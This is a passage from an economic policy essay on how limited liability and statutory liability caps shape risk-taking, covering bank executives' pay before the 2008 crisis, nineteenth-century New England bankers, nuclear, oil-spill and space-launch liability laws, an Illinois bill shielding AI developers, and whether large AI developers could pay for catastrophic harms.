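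The gains are just as ambiguous, because executives who sincerely believed in mortgage securities would also have collected large bonuses and sold shares to spread their risk. Bhagat and Bolton argue that managers knew more than investors did. In their example, a strategy earns $500 million a year in five years out of six and loses $5 billion in the sixth, but investors think the loss would be only $1 billion. The strategy actually loses an average of $417 million a year. Investors expect an average gain of $250 million, so the share price rises and managers can sell at the higher price.

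To support this, Bhagat and Bolton compare CEOs' net share sales between 2000 and 2008 with the shares they held at the start. Median net sales were 60% of initial holdings at the 14 large institutions and 4% at banks that took no government rescue money. This fits Bhagat and Bolton's account, but very large banks also tend to pay more in shares, which gives their CEOs more to sell. Direct evidence of what the CEOs believed about the possible losses would be much more useful than their trading records.

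### Shares in a bank that is mostly debt

Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured the reward for volatility using options alone. They acknowledged that this measure could understate the reward at banks, because shares in a heavily indebted company also behave like options.

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and can either keep them safe or take a gamble that leaves it with 112 or 86, at even odds. If it owes 95, shareholders get 5 from the safe choice and an average of 8.5 from the gamble. If it owes 60, they get 40 from the safe choice and an average of 39 from the gamble. A CEO who owns 1% of the shares and no options therefore gains, on average, from gambling at the first bank and loses at the second. The first bank is the realistic one, since the banks that Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied had tangible common equity averaging only 6.7% of their assets.

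In *Leverage, CEO Risk–Taking Incentives, and Bank Failure during the 2007–2010 Financial Crisis*, Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú tested this idea on 129 large American financial companies. They counted 19 as failures, including several, such as Bear Stearns, that other banks bought with official help. They then compared companies at the 25th percentile of delta with those at the 75th. Among companies with little debt by the sample's standards, the chance of failure was 5 percentage points higher for those with the higher delta. Among heavily indebted companies, it was 9 points higher, a large difference given that the average chance was 15%. In a narrower comparison of bank holding companies, the differences were about 5 and 23 points. Vega again made no clear difference.

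A CEO with a large shareholding had a reason to gamble if much of any loss would fall on lenders, which could explain the puzzle in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's results. If so, giving CEOs more shares would make a bank more dangerous unless it also had more capital.

But nineteen failures is a small sample, and the direction of causation is uncertain. Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú cite Cheng and colleagues, who argue that banks in riskier businesses may have to pay their CEOs differently. The pattern was also weaker in the calmer years before and after the crisis. Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú think this is because ordinary measures of risk miss the danger of many banks getting into trouble together.

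Evidence from an older crisis supports the same conclusion. According to Koudijs and colleagues, Calomiris and Carlson found that American banks in the crisis of 1893 were less likely to fail if their managers owned more shares. Those banks had much less debt, and their shareholders could lose more than they had invested.

### Deposit insurance and expected bailouts

People who lend to a bank, including its depositors, can discourage it from gambling by demanding more interest or taking their money out. They have little reason to do either if they expect someone else to cover their losses.

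In the example of the bank that owes 95, uninsured depositors who know about the gamble would demand a repayment of 104, because half the time they would get only 86. The gamble would then bring shareholders an average of 4, less than the 5 they get from the safe choice. A fixed repayment of 104 would not by itself stop a bank from gambling once it had the money, but depositors who can withdraw at any time can insist on new terms as soon as they notice the gamble.

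Deposit insurance removes this pressure. If the insurer charges every bank the same fee, whatever its risk, insured depositors will accept 95. (The table leaves out the fee, which would be the same for both choices.)

| Bank's choice and who covers a loss | Repayment promised | Shareholders' average | Public's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe choice | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Gamble, no protection for depositors | 104 | 4 | 0 |
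| Gamble, rescue expected in four failures out of five | 96 | 8 | 4 |
| Gamble, full insurance at a flat fee | 95 | 8.5 | 4.5 |

An expected bailout can have nearly the same effect without a formal guarantee, as the third row shows. Such a bailout also covers large lenders whose claims exceed the deposit insurance limit.

A rescue can protect a bank's lenders without protecting its shareholders. When JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear Stearns in March 2008, it offered $2 a share, more than 90% below the previous closing price, and later raised the offer to $10. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, supported the deal by funding the purchase of troubled assets. Shareholders lost most of their money, but Bear Stearns did not default on its debts. Lenders who expect to be repaid in a rescue have less reason to charge a bank for risk, and its shareholders benefit from the cheaper borrowing as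 long as the bank survives.

An insurer could restore the incentive by charging for risk. A fee of 4.5 for the gamble would cut the shareholders' average to 4, but the insurer would need to know which choice the bank had made. Fahlenbrach and Stulz describe earlier work by Crawford, Ezzell and Miles, who found that CEOs' pay became more closely tied to performance after deregulation, especially at banks with little capital. Crawford and colleagues took this as a sign that badly priced deposit insurance was encouraging risk.

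Studies of the 2008 crisis cannot separate the effect of hoping for a rescue from that of pay. Boyallian and Ruiz-Verdú got the same results when they counted Citigroup and Bank of America as failures because of the huge government aid both received. The two rescues therefore did not distort the comparison, but the result doesn't show how much the hope of a rescue had encouraged banks to take risks. Banks that had neither insurance nor much hope of a bailout help show the effect of bankers' own liability.

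### Bankers and their wives in New England

In the nineteenth century, lawmakers tried to keep bankers careful by making shareholders responsible for more of the losses. British bank shareholders faced unlimited liability for much of the century. Most American bank shareholders had double liability after 1863, so they could lose their investment and then owe as much again. The federal regulator pursued these claims strictly but eventually collected only 41% of the $6.8 million it demanded in the 1870s. American lawmakers had largely abolished double liability by 1933.

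In some states, certain banks had ordinary limited liability instead. Koudijs and colleagues cite studies in which those banks borrowed more and were more likely to fail, but the states may have differed in other ways. The New England study avoids this problem by comparing bankers within a state.

A bank president there received a flat salary, with no bonus or options, and often controlled the bank. The roughly 100 presidents whose shareholdings are known owned an average of 20% of their banks. If the bank failed, the president could also lose other property under double liability, and the date of the president's wedding affected how much of the family's wealth was at risk.

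Under common law, a wife's money and other movable property became her husband's when they married, so his creditors could take it. New laws ended this for couples who married after they passed, starting with Rhode Island and Maine in 1844 and ending with Vermont in 1862. A husband could not protect his own wealth by transferring it to his wife. Koudijs and colleagues compared bank presidents whose wives' property was protected with presidents of similar age in the same county whose wives' property was not, and accounted for each man's age at first marriage. They had the necessary information for 413 of the region's 494 national banks in 1873.

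Elijah Drew is one example. He married his second wife in 1855, late enough for one of the new laws to protect her property, and she later inherited an estate of $250,000. Drew started a bank in Boston in 1872, kept little cash and made large loans that later proved to depend on land speculation in Texas. The bank collapsed in 1877. The regulator claimed $140,000 from him and got none of it, because he had mortgaged his main asset, a hotel, for more than it was worth. His wife promised to help but then changed her mind.

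Before the crash of 1873, the ratio of loans and securities to capital was 9.6 percentage points higher at banks with shielded presidents than at other banks. The average across both groups was about 134% in 1873. Adding all the age controls reduced the difference to 7.8 points. Shielded presidents reported about as many overdue loans as others but were less likely to write them down, which let them keep paying dividends. After the crash, examiners of their banks found more loans that broke the legal limits on lending to one borrower or against property. In the published version of the study, Koudijs and colleagues describe some of the loans as fraudulent.

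In the depression that followed, these banks had suffered extra losses equal to about 5% of their 1873 capital by 1877. Their deposits fell by about 7% more than other banks' in the first panic, and the gap reached 13% in 1877. The effects on borrowing and losses were largest where the president's wife came from a relatively rich family, as one would expect if her protected wealth caused them. Higher borrowing before the crash explains only a small part of the extra losses, so the presidents' choice of loans and their response to the crisis probably mattered more.

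Depositors punished the riskier banks, but mostly after the damage was done. Bankers could also avoid this punishment for a while. One shielded president in New Hampshire raised the interest rate on deposits to 6% and expanded quickly, but deposits fell from $440,000 to $280,000 when the bad debts appeared.

Shielded presidents may have differed from the others in ways that also affected borrowing. They were about ten years younger on average, and 45% of them had remarried, compared with 11% of the others. Koudijs and colleagues treat a first wife's death as chance, and they found no sign that future bankers had delayed their weddings to benefit from the laws. Larger and more indebted banks were slightly more likely to appoint shielded presidents, but the difference was too small to measure reliably. Controlling for the family's wealth did not change the effect on borrowing. Some hidden difference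 is still possible, but it would have to match the pattern of wedding dates across six states that changed their laws in different years.

More risk is not necessarily bad if it funds useful investment. To test whether it did, Koudijs and colleagues checked which of about 1,000 manufacturers in the 1870 census used steam engines, then a modern technology with a high initial cost. Manufacturers in counties with more bank capital were more likely to have one, but it made no difference whether shielded presidents controlled that capital. The test has few controls and covers only one kind of investment, so it may have missed some benefits of limited liability. By the end of the decade, though, the shielded presidents' banks had cut their lending by about 8% more than other banks.

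### Partnerships and unlimited liability

Investment banks were once partnerships whose owners were personally liable for the debts, but many became limited-liability companies in the late twentieth century. Koudijs and colleagues point out that governments were deregulating finance at the same time, though critics often blame the later risk-taking on the change in liability. Diao, Golubov and Pandes (2026), in *Limited Liability in Investment Banking and Firms' Access to Capital*, found that banks that made the change began to sell shares for less predictable companies and bonds for companies with lower credit ratings. Existing clients' share prices fell on news of the change, and those clients later invested less. But the study found no drop in the quality of the companies whose shares and bonds the banks sold, so some of the extra risk may have come from helping promising companies that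 a cautious partnership would have refused.

Full personal liability also has drawbacks. In *Choosing To Fail*, Anderson, Calomiris and Rhee (2026) studied California banks during and after the crisis of 1893. Shareholders in state-chartered banks had unlimited liability, while those in national banks had double liability. At the state banks, managers with more of their own wealth at risk were more likely to close the bank in an orderly way before it failed. This link was weaker at national banks. But unlimited liability also made lending shrink more in the downturn, because the exposed California bankers were being cautious. The New England bankers, who were shielded from liability, cut lending because they had not been careful enough earlier.

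It is hard to say how strongly personal liability would affect a modern bank, partly because banks have grown much faster than bankers' fortunes. In New England, the median president's household had assets equal to about a tenth of the median bank's. In Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample, the median CEO's shares and options were worth $35.6 million, about 0.2% of the median bank's $15.5 billion in assets.

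Such a stake could cover very little of a large bank's losses, but fear of losing it might still make the CEO more careful.

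## Laws that cap liability for catastrophic accidents

American lawmakers once made bank shareholders liable for more than they had invested. Congress later capped what companies in a few dangerous industries have to pay for an accident, even if they are solvent. These laws cover nuclear power, offshore oil and commercial space launches, and in 2026 Illinois legislators considered a much broader one for AI developers.

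### What a cap adds to limited assets

A liability cap, a statutory limit on the damages an injurer must pay, matters only if it is lower than what the company could have paid without it. In the care example, the company has assets of 1,000 and could cause an accident that does 5,000 of harm. Under strict liability it already ignores the 4,000 it could not pay, so a cap of 2,000 changes nothing, but a cap of 100 would lead it to ignore 4,900.

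| Cap | Most the company can lose | Care chosen | Chance of an accident | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or above 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 1 in 500 | 5.2 | 13.2 |
| 500 | 500 | 1.8 | 1 in 250 | 3.8 | 21.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | 50.0 |

The cap of 100 saves the company about 4 on average and costs the victims about 41. Most of the victims' extra loss comes from accidents that the company no longer prevents, not from smaller payments after each accident.

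A cap reduces care most at companies that could have paid in full. In the example, a company with assets of 5,000 would cut its spending on care from 6.4 to nothing. A negligence rule would not prevent this. Companies meet a required standard of 6.4 only if they have at least about 1,840 to lose, so under any lower cap even the richest company would ignore it. Higher caps can also discourage containment. If the company could buy containment separately, any cap between 500 and about 3,700 would give it a reason not to.

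A cap can also weaken the caution that comes from franchise value. A company that owes 5,000 after an accident will fail and lose its future profits, but one that owes only 100 because of a cap may survive and keep them. If customers would leave or regulators would close the business anyway, the owners would still lose those profits, so they still have that reason to be careful.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

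Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants without a limit on what an accident could cost them. The *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describes how the scheme now works.

The owner of each site must buy $500 million of private insurance for harm to outsiders. If an accident does more harm than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a surcharge of up to 5%. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes this second layer as self-insurance by the industry. Altogether the scheme can raise a little over $16 billion.

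Here is how it would divide the cost of an accident that did $50 billion of harm.

| Who pays | Amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Insurers of the site | 0.5 |
| Owners of all 95 reactors | 15.0 |
| The same owners, through the surcharge | 0.75 |
| Nobody, unless Congress votes for more | 33.7 |

The owner of the damaged reactor would contribute about $166 million, the same as every other owner and about a third of 1% of the harm.

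The money might also arrive slowly, because Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations limits the main payment to $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, and collecting all of it would take seven annual instalments. However, each owner must show every year that it can pay, for example with a bond or a letter of credit, and the NRC may pay for an owner that defaults and then recover the money.

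Because owners share the bill for an accident, the liability scheme gives each of them little reason to be careful and a much stronger reason to want the others to be careful. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that uses up the whole fund. The owner of one reactor can then expect to pay about $1,700 a year for accidents at its own plant and about $156,000 a year for accidents at the other 94.

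The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. According to Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, the owners' mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, requires its members to join the institute. The institute once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by taking its unheeded warnings to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Trout attributes the institute's influence partly to peer pressure and the threat of regulation, so shared premiums probably don't fully explain it.

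An owner also stands to lose the reactor. If the plant is worth $5 billion, the same 1 in 100,000 chance adds $50,000 a year to the owner's expected loss, about thirty times what it expects to pay in damages for its own accidents. The owner therefore has a strong reason to prevent a meltdown, but a weaker one to limit the harm to the surrounding area once the reactor is beyond saving.

### Oil spills and Deepwater Horizon

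The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 requires the company responsible for an offshore spill to pay the full cost of removing the oil, but caps its liability for other losses, such as the income of people who can no longer fish. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2023), which administers offshore leases, raised this cap for offshore facilities from $137.7 million to $167.8 million, which only made up for six years of inflation.

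The limit does not apply if the company caused the spill through gross negligence, willful misconduct or a violation of a federal safety rule. It also does not apply if the company fails to report the spill or to cooperate with the clean-up.

When the Deepwater Horizon exploded in 2010, the liability limit was $75 million. BP, which was responsible for the well, announced that it would not rely on the limit and set up a $20 billion fund for claims. In 2014, a federal judge found that BP had been grossly negligent. In 2015, BP agreed to settle with the federal government and five states for about $20.8 billion. BP has put its total bill at roughly $65 billion, more than 800 times the limit, including clean-up, penalties and private claims.

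The cap did almost nothing to protect BP after the disaster. It may also have done little to encourage risk beforehand, because a company planning a dangerous well could hardly count on investigators finding no safety violations after a disaster. But BP's payments also depended on its size. A driller with $1 billion in assets could have paid less than 2% of BP's bill, even without the cap.

The exceptions could even make a cap useful. In the care example, a company with assets of 2,000 spends 4.6 on care under strict liability, for an expected total cost of 6.6. If the law capped its damages at 100 only when it had spent 6.4, the best level of care, complying would reduce its expected total cost to about 6.5, so it would comply. Like a negligence rule, this fails for a company with assets of only 1,000, and it depends on the law requiring the right precautions.

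### Commercial space launches

A launch company's liability has no upper limit, but it excludes a middle range of losses. The company must insure against the largest loss that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considers reasonably likely, known as the maximum probable loss. According to PolicyRisk's *Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, the required insurance is limited to $500 million for claims by third parties and $100 million for damage to government property, or to the amount available on the world market if that is less.

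If claims exceed the required insurance, the federal government may pay up to the next $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since 1989. *Commercial Space Launches*, a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, put that amount at about $2.7 billion in 2012. The company is again liable for claims beyond the government's share.

The government's promise is conditional and temporary. The U.S. Code's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements* makes payment depend on Congress providing the money and excludes harm from the company's willful misconduct. In December 2024, SpaceNews reported that a defense bill would extend the promise's expiration from September 2025 to September 2028, and Congress passed the extension.

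Tying the insurance to each launch has an advantage over a single national figure, because a company that plans a more dangerous flight may have to buy more cover and so pay for some of the extra risk before it launches. But the company pays nothing for the government layer. If a launch could do $2 billion of harm, a precaution that halved the damage would save taxpayers $1 billion without saving the company any money.

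### Why lawmakers choose caps

Supporters of caps usually begin by arguing that insurers also have limited assets and can't promise to pay an unlimited sum for a kind of accident that has hardly ever happened. Trout argues that without a cap, premiums for catastrophic AI risks would be prohibitive.

An insurer can limit its own policy without any cap on the company's liability, which weakens the argument that insurance requires a cap. The insurer of the fertilizer store in West, Texas, for example, limited its policy to $1 million. A liability cap protects the company's other assets once the policy runs out. It is necessary for insurance only if the law requires companies to insure everything they might owe, because no company could meet that requirement if its liability were unlimited.

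One argument for caps is that a company may refuse to build something useful if one accident could take all its assets. Limited liability already protects its shareholders' other wealth, so a cap mainly helps companies that have a lot to lose, such as a large utility with many plants. Without a cap, such a utility might put each reactor in a separate company with few assets, which would leave victims worse off than a cap with enough money set aside to pay claims up to the limit.

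Caps can also be reasonable when they protect people who benefit from a product in ways that don't add to the company's profits. In the launch example, the product would have been worthwhile if customers had gained an extra 31. But a cap is a clumsy way to reward a company for providing such benefits. A government could instead pay the company for producing something useful and leave it fully liable for accidents, which would encourage production without discouraging care.

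The best argument for caps is that lawmakers can trade them for protections victims need. Victims can collect only a limited amount, but they don't have to prove that the company was careless, and they know that money will be available. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how the Paris Convention, which covers nuclear accidents in much of Europe, combines at least €700 million of private insurance with €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together.

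The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows that such a scheme can pay quickly. Insurers had money available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to evacuees and compensated more than 600 people and families for lost wages. Disputed claims took much longer, and the last lawsuit ended only in 2003. The insurers paid about $71 million in total, well below the $140 million then available in the first layer, so the accident did not test the scheme's limit.

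### The subsidy and the missing evidence on care

When harm exceeds a cap, victims or taxpayers bear the rest. The average value of that unpaid harm is a subsidy to the industry, although it doesn't appear in any government budget until an accident happens. The subsidy also makes the industry's product look cheaper than less dangerous alternatives.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the subsidy from the Price-Anderson Act's liability limit at about $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and about $22 million after Congress raised the limit in 1988. They inferred the chance of very large accidents from the premiums that insurers charged for smaller amounts of cover. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found a flaw in the calculation and reduced the post-1988 estimate to about $2.3 million.

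A large reactor can generate about 8 billion kilowatt-hours in a year, so these two estimates for the period after 1988 come to about 0.28 and 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour. Correcting one step of the calculation reduced the estimated subsidy from noticeable to very small. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because premiums for the first few hundred million dollars of harm contain little information about a disaster costing a hundred times as much, and insurers had almost no such disasters to learn from.

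The subsidy estimates value the missing insurance at the plants' existing level of safety, so even a perfect estimate would not show whether the cap makes plants more dangerous. To measure that effect, a researcher would need to know how the same plants would operate without the cap.

There is very little direct evidence on whether the liability cap affects reactor safety. Every large American reactor operates under the same limit, so there are no uncapped reactors to compare them with. Comparing the years before and after 1988 wouldn't help much either, because the NRC and the industry had spent the previous decade changing safety practices after Three Mile Island. A plant that neglects safety can also lose its licence, regardless of what it would owe in damages. If regulators already force owners to take more care than liability would, raising or lowering the cap might make no difference.

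The effect of liability is similarly hard to isolate for the Oil Pollution Act, which increased tanker owners' liability but also required new tankers to have double hulls. A later fall in tanker spills could be due to either change.

The closest evidence comes from Akey and Appel's study of the *Bestfoods* ruling, which protected parent companies and so reduced what victims and the government could collect, much as a cap does. After the ruling, the companies' plants released more toxic waste into the ground. The study is a good reason to expect caps to make companies less careful where regulation leaves them some choice, but it concerns routine pollution, and regulators inspect a chemical plant's waste much less closely than a reactor.

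### The Illinois shield for AI developers

The American nuclear and launch laws both require companies to arrange a large amount of money for victims. SB 3444, an Illinois bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would have reduced AI developers' liability without requiring them to arrange any money for victims. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), applies to a "frontier model", meaning one whose training takes more than 10²⁶ computational operations or costs more than $100 million in computing.

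The bill would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms", which it defines as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through conduct that had no meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person had done it.

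To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report on its tests and precautions. A developer with such a protocol could qualify instead by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

A demanding condition can increase care, as the oil example showed, but the Illinois conditions are not demanding. The developer writes its own protocol, and the bill requires it to summarize its tests, risk thresholds and precautions without setting a minimum standard for any of them. Because a developer could lose the shield by breaking its protocol before release, it has a reason to follow the protocol but also a reason to promise little in it.

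Because of the bill's size threshold, a developer could save money if an accident just below the threshold got worse. Ordinary law would still apply to smaller harms, so a developer whose model caused $900 million of property damage might owe all of it. If the damage reached $1.1 billion and the developer met the bill's conditions, it would owe nothing. Under an ordinary cap, it would still owe damages up to the limit.

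OpenAI supported the bill in April, and a spokesperson said it would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The company also hoped that state laws would lead to a national framework. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and said that transparency laws should keep companies accountable. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) also quotes two law professors who criticized the bill. Anat Lior said that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities typically face liability whatever their state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Gabriel Weil thought developers would get near-total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

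OpenAI changed its position within weeks. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes written testimony in which Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the state Senate that the company did not support the liability shield. She wrote that OpenAI had backed the bill as part of a coordinated approach to safety, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the shield for support. Her explanation is a little hard to accept, since the shield was the bill's central provision and Cutinello, reporting on a hearing, described the bill as an OpenAI initiative.

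The bill never reached a floor vote. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the last recorded action was the Senate's return of the bill to the Assignments Committee on May 22. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports that it requires large AI companies to adopt plans for reducing risk and undergo annual independent audits.

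The new law omits the SB 3444 shield but gives victims no new way to recover their losses. According to the Legal Examiner, only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and people injured by an AI system must rely on existing law, such as negligence and product liability.

### A nuclear-style scheme for AI

Trout also proposes limiting what AI developers owe, but in exchange for compulsory insurance and a much stricter rule about who pays. The scheme would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused or easily could have caused catastrophic losses.

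Under this proposal, developers would be strictly liable. Their liability would also be exclusive, meaning the developer alone would pay even if a business using the model had contributed to the accident. This would reduce litigation and stop one accident from producing claims against many insured companies. Exclusive liability would give businesses that use AI less incentive to prevent harm, but Trout cites research finding that developers can usually prevent it more cheaply and that users can do less as systems become more autonomous.

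Trout argues that a cap need not encourage risk, because a company's assets already limit what it can lose. A cap well above those assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would make the company pay for more of the risk. The care example supports this. The table compares rules for a company with assets of 100, assuming it can meet the conditions of an Illinois-style shield at no cost.

| Rule | Care chosen | Chance of an accident | Company's expected cost | Money for victims after an accident |
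|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no insurance | 0 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Illinois-style shield | 0 | 1 in 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap of 1,000 with full insurance, insurer can check care | 3.2 | 1 in 500 | 5.2 | 1,000 |
| Cap of 1,000 with full insurance, insurer cannot check care | 0 | 1 in 100 | 10.0 | 1,000 |

The third row is a large improvement on the first, though victims would still collect only 20 cents on the dollar. The last row shows that care no longer improves if the insurer can't check it.

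The cap also has to stay above what the company could pay without insurance. If a developer with assets of 5,000 came under the same cap, its care would fall from 6.4 to 3.2. A cap high enough for a young company could therefore make it less careful after a few very profitable years. Price-Anderson's payments rise with inflation, but an AI company's assets may grow much faster than prices.

Trout suggests that a cap much above about $200 billion would probably not produce more care and would only reduce AI development. That would be true if a developer facing a $200 billion loss had already bought every useful precaution. In the care example, a company facing a $200 billion loss spends nothing on care, while the best level of spending for a $5 trillion disaster is $6.4 billion. The example's numbers are invented, but there is no good measurement yet of how quickly extra spending on AI safety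 stops helping. If a project is worthwhile to its developer only because other people bear most of its risk, reducing that activity is a benefit of higher liability.

Much of Trout's case rests on what insurers would do besides paying claims. They would have few past disasters from which to calculate premiums, so they would have to study how accidents might happen and monitor developers closely, much as American nuclear insurers send specialised engineers to inspect plants. Insurers would probably also have to pool their money to offer enough cover. With little competition between them, they would have more reason to fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules, because no rival could benefit without sharing the cost. Trout expects insurers to add to regulation rather than replace it, and would have the government cover risks that private insurers cannot.

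The comparison with nuclear power has limits. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear energy the closest parallel to AI among the industries it examines, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks are less clear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* expects disputes over what counts as an insurable AI incident and how much cover different incidents need. An insurer can inspect a reactor's cooling system against decades of engineering experience. The yearly audits in Illinois will check whether AI developers follow their own safety plans, but an insurer still won't know how likely a disaster is if they do.

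## How AI harms compare with what developers could pay

The company in the launch example had $100 billion and could cause $5 trillion of harm. Those numbers were invented, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar amount of money, according to the finances it published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

### Cash, insurance and market value

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's reading of the prospectus, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The initial public offering (IPO) in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Some of that may have gone to existing shareholders selling their shares, so the company probably has between $131 billion and $212 billion.

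OpenAI had raised more than $180 billion by June 2026, according to Semafor's *OpenAI files to go public in major test of AI investment boom*, but it was still spending more than it earned. In November it reportedly raised $11 billion more (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Elon Musk's xAI merged with his rocket company SpaceX in February. SpaceX then held an IPO with a target value of about $1.8 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026).

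| Developer | Money held or raised | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $131 billion held before the IPO, plus up to $81 billion from it | About $1.7 trillion (November) |
| OpenAI | More than $180 billion raised by June, partly spent | $1.25 trillion (November) |
| SpaceX, including xAI | $75 billion raised in its IPO | About $1.8 trillion (target in June) |

Much less is known about insurance. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, found it unclear from public records whether leading developers had liability insurance. Anthropic has some, but it told investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for a severe AI incident (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The company added that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or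 expertise to cover such an incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The policies may have had low limits or excluded some of the claims.

Insurance is unlikely to add much to what the richest developers could pay, though it would matter far more to a start-up. A $5 billion policy, ten times what the owner of an American nuclear site must buy, would add less than 4% to Anthropic's $131 billion.

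### Why market value is not a fund for victims

Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. When investors buy shares from each other, the money goes to the seller, not the company. The company can raise money from its market value only by selling new shares, and after a disaster it would have to accept whatever price investors would then pay.

That price can change a lot even without a disaster. In early November, Anthropic planned to sell its shares for $70 to $78, which valued it at up to $1.4 trillion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and closed that day at just over $97 (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Between the opening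 and the close, the company's value fell by about $260 billion, twice the cash it held before the IPO.

A company can pay for a disaster in full if the damages are less than its cash plus the value of its remaining business. Suppose a developer has $131 billion in cash and a business worth another $1,570 billion. If an accident leaves the business with 30% of its value, the developer could in principle raise enough to pay about $600 billion. If the business keeps only 5%, the limit falls to about $210 billion, and if regulators shut it down, the developer has only its $131 billion in cash.

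BP was able to pay roughly $65 billion after Deepwater Horizon because its other oil fields kept producing. If one of an AI developer's models caused a catastrophe, customers could stop using all of them, and the developer might have no comparable business left. It could sell its software and computers to raise money for victims, but Friedman warns that a failed developer's staff and assets might end up with less scrupulous companies or foreign competitors.

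Victims would also have to share the cash with other creditors. Anthropic has promised to spend about $800 billion on computing power, by Mowshowitz's count. It has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other people's losses without limit.

Suppose an accident closes the company and a court awards victims $125 billion. The company's $131 billion in cash would just cover the award. But if computing suppliers also claim $200 billion for broken contracts, and rank equally with the victims, both groups would get about 40 cents on the dollar, leaving the victims with only about $50 billion. The suppliers' claims could be much smaller than the full $800 billion because they could rent their computers to others.

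### Developers inside larger groups

Anthropic and OpenAI have rich investors, but limited liability protects those investors too. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. If OpenAI caused a disaster, these companies could lose only what they had invested.

Google's position is different because it both develops the Gemini models and runs the search engine. Victims who won a case against Google could claim against its search advertising profits, which might continue after an AI accident. They would not need to prove that Google's parent, Alphabet, was liable.

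A group could make this harder by moving its AI work into a separate subsidiary with few assets. Victims would then have to show that the parent was responsible. Under the *Bestfoods* ruling on pollution, a parent was liable as an operator only if it ran the facility itself. A court that applied similar reasoning to AI might hold a parent liable if the parent's own staff had decided to release the dangerous model, but might not if the subsidiary had made that decision. The same question arises at SpaceX if xAI remains a separate legal entity.

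A developer that belongs to a large corporate group may be the most or the least able to pay, depending on which company in the group a court holds liable.

### From a cyberattack to human extinction

The next table compares three types of developer. The first is a start-up with $2 billion, or a subsidiary with the same amount whose parent is not liable. The second is an independent company with Anthropic's $131 billion and no other creditors. The third is a large corporate group from which victims can collect up to $500 billion, an assumed figure. The table leaves out insurance and any money a developer could raise after an accident.

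| Harm | Start-up or protected subsidiary | Independent company | Large group that is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, $1 billion | Pays in full | Pays in full | Pays in full |
| Disaster like Hurricane Katrina, $125 billion | Pays 1.6% | Pays in full, barely | Pays in full |
| Pandemic, $16 trillion | Pays 0.01% | Pays 0.8% | Pays 3% |
| Human extinction | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |

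Friedman cites what Hurricane Katrina and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States, and argues that an AI system could help someone cause even greater damage. The three developers become judgment-proof, or unable to pay damages in full, at harms of $2 billion, $131 billion and $500 billion.

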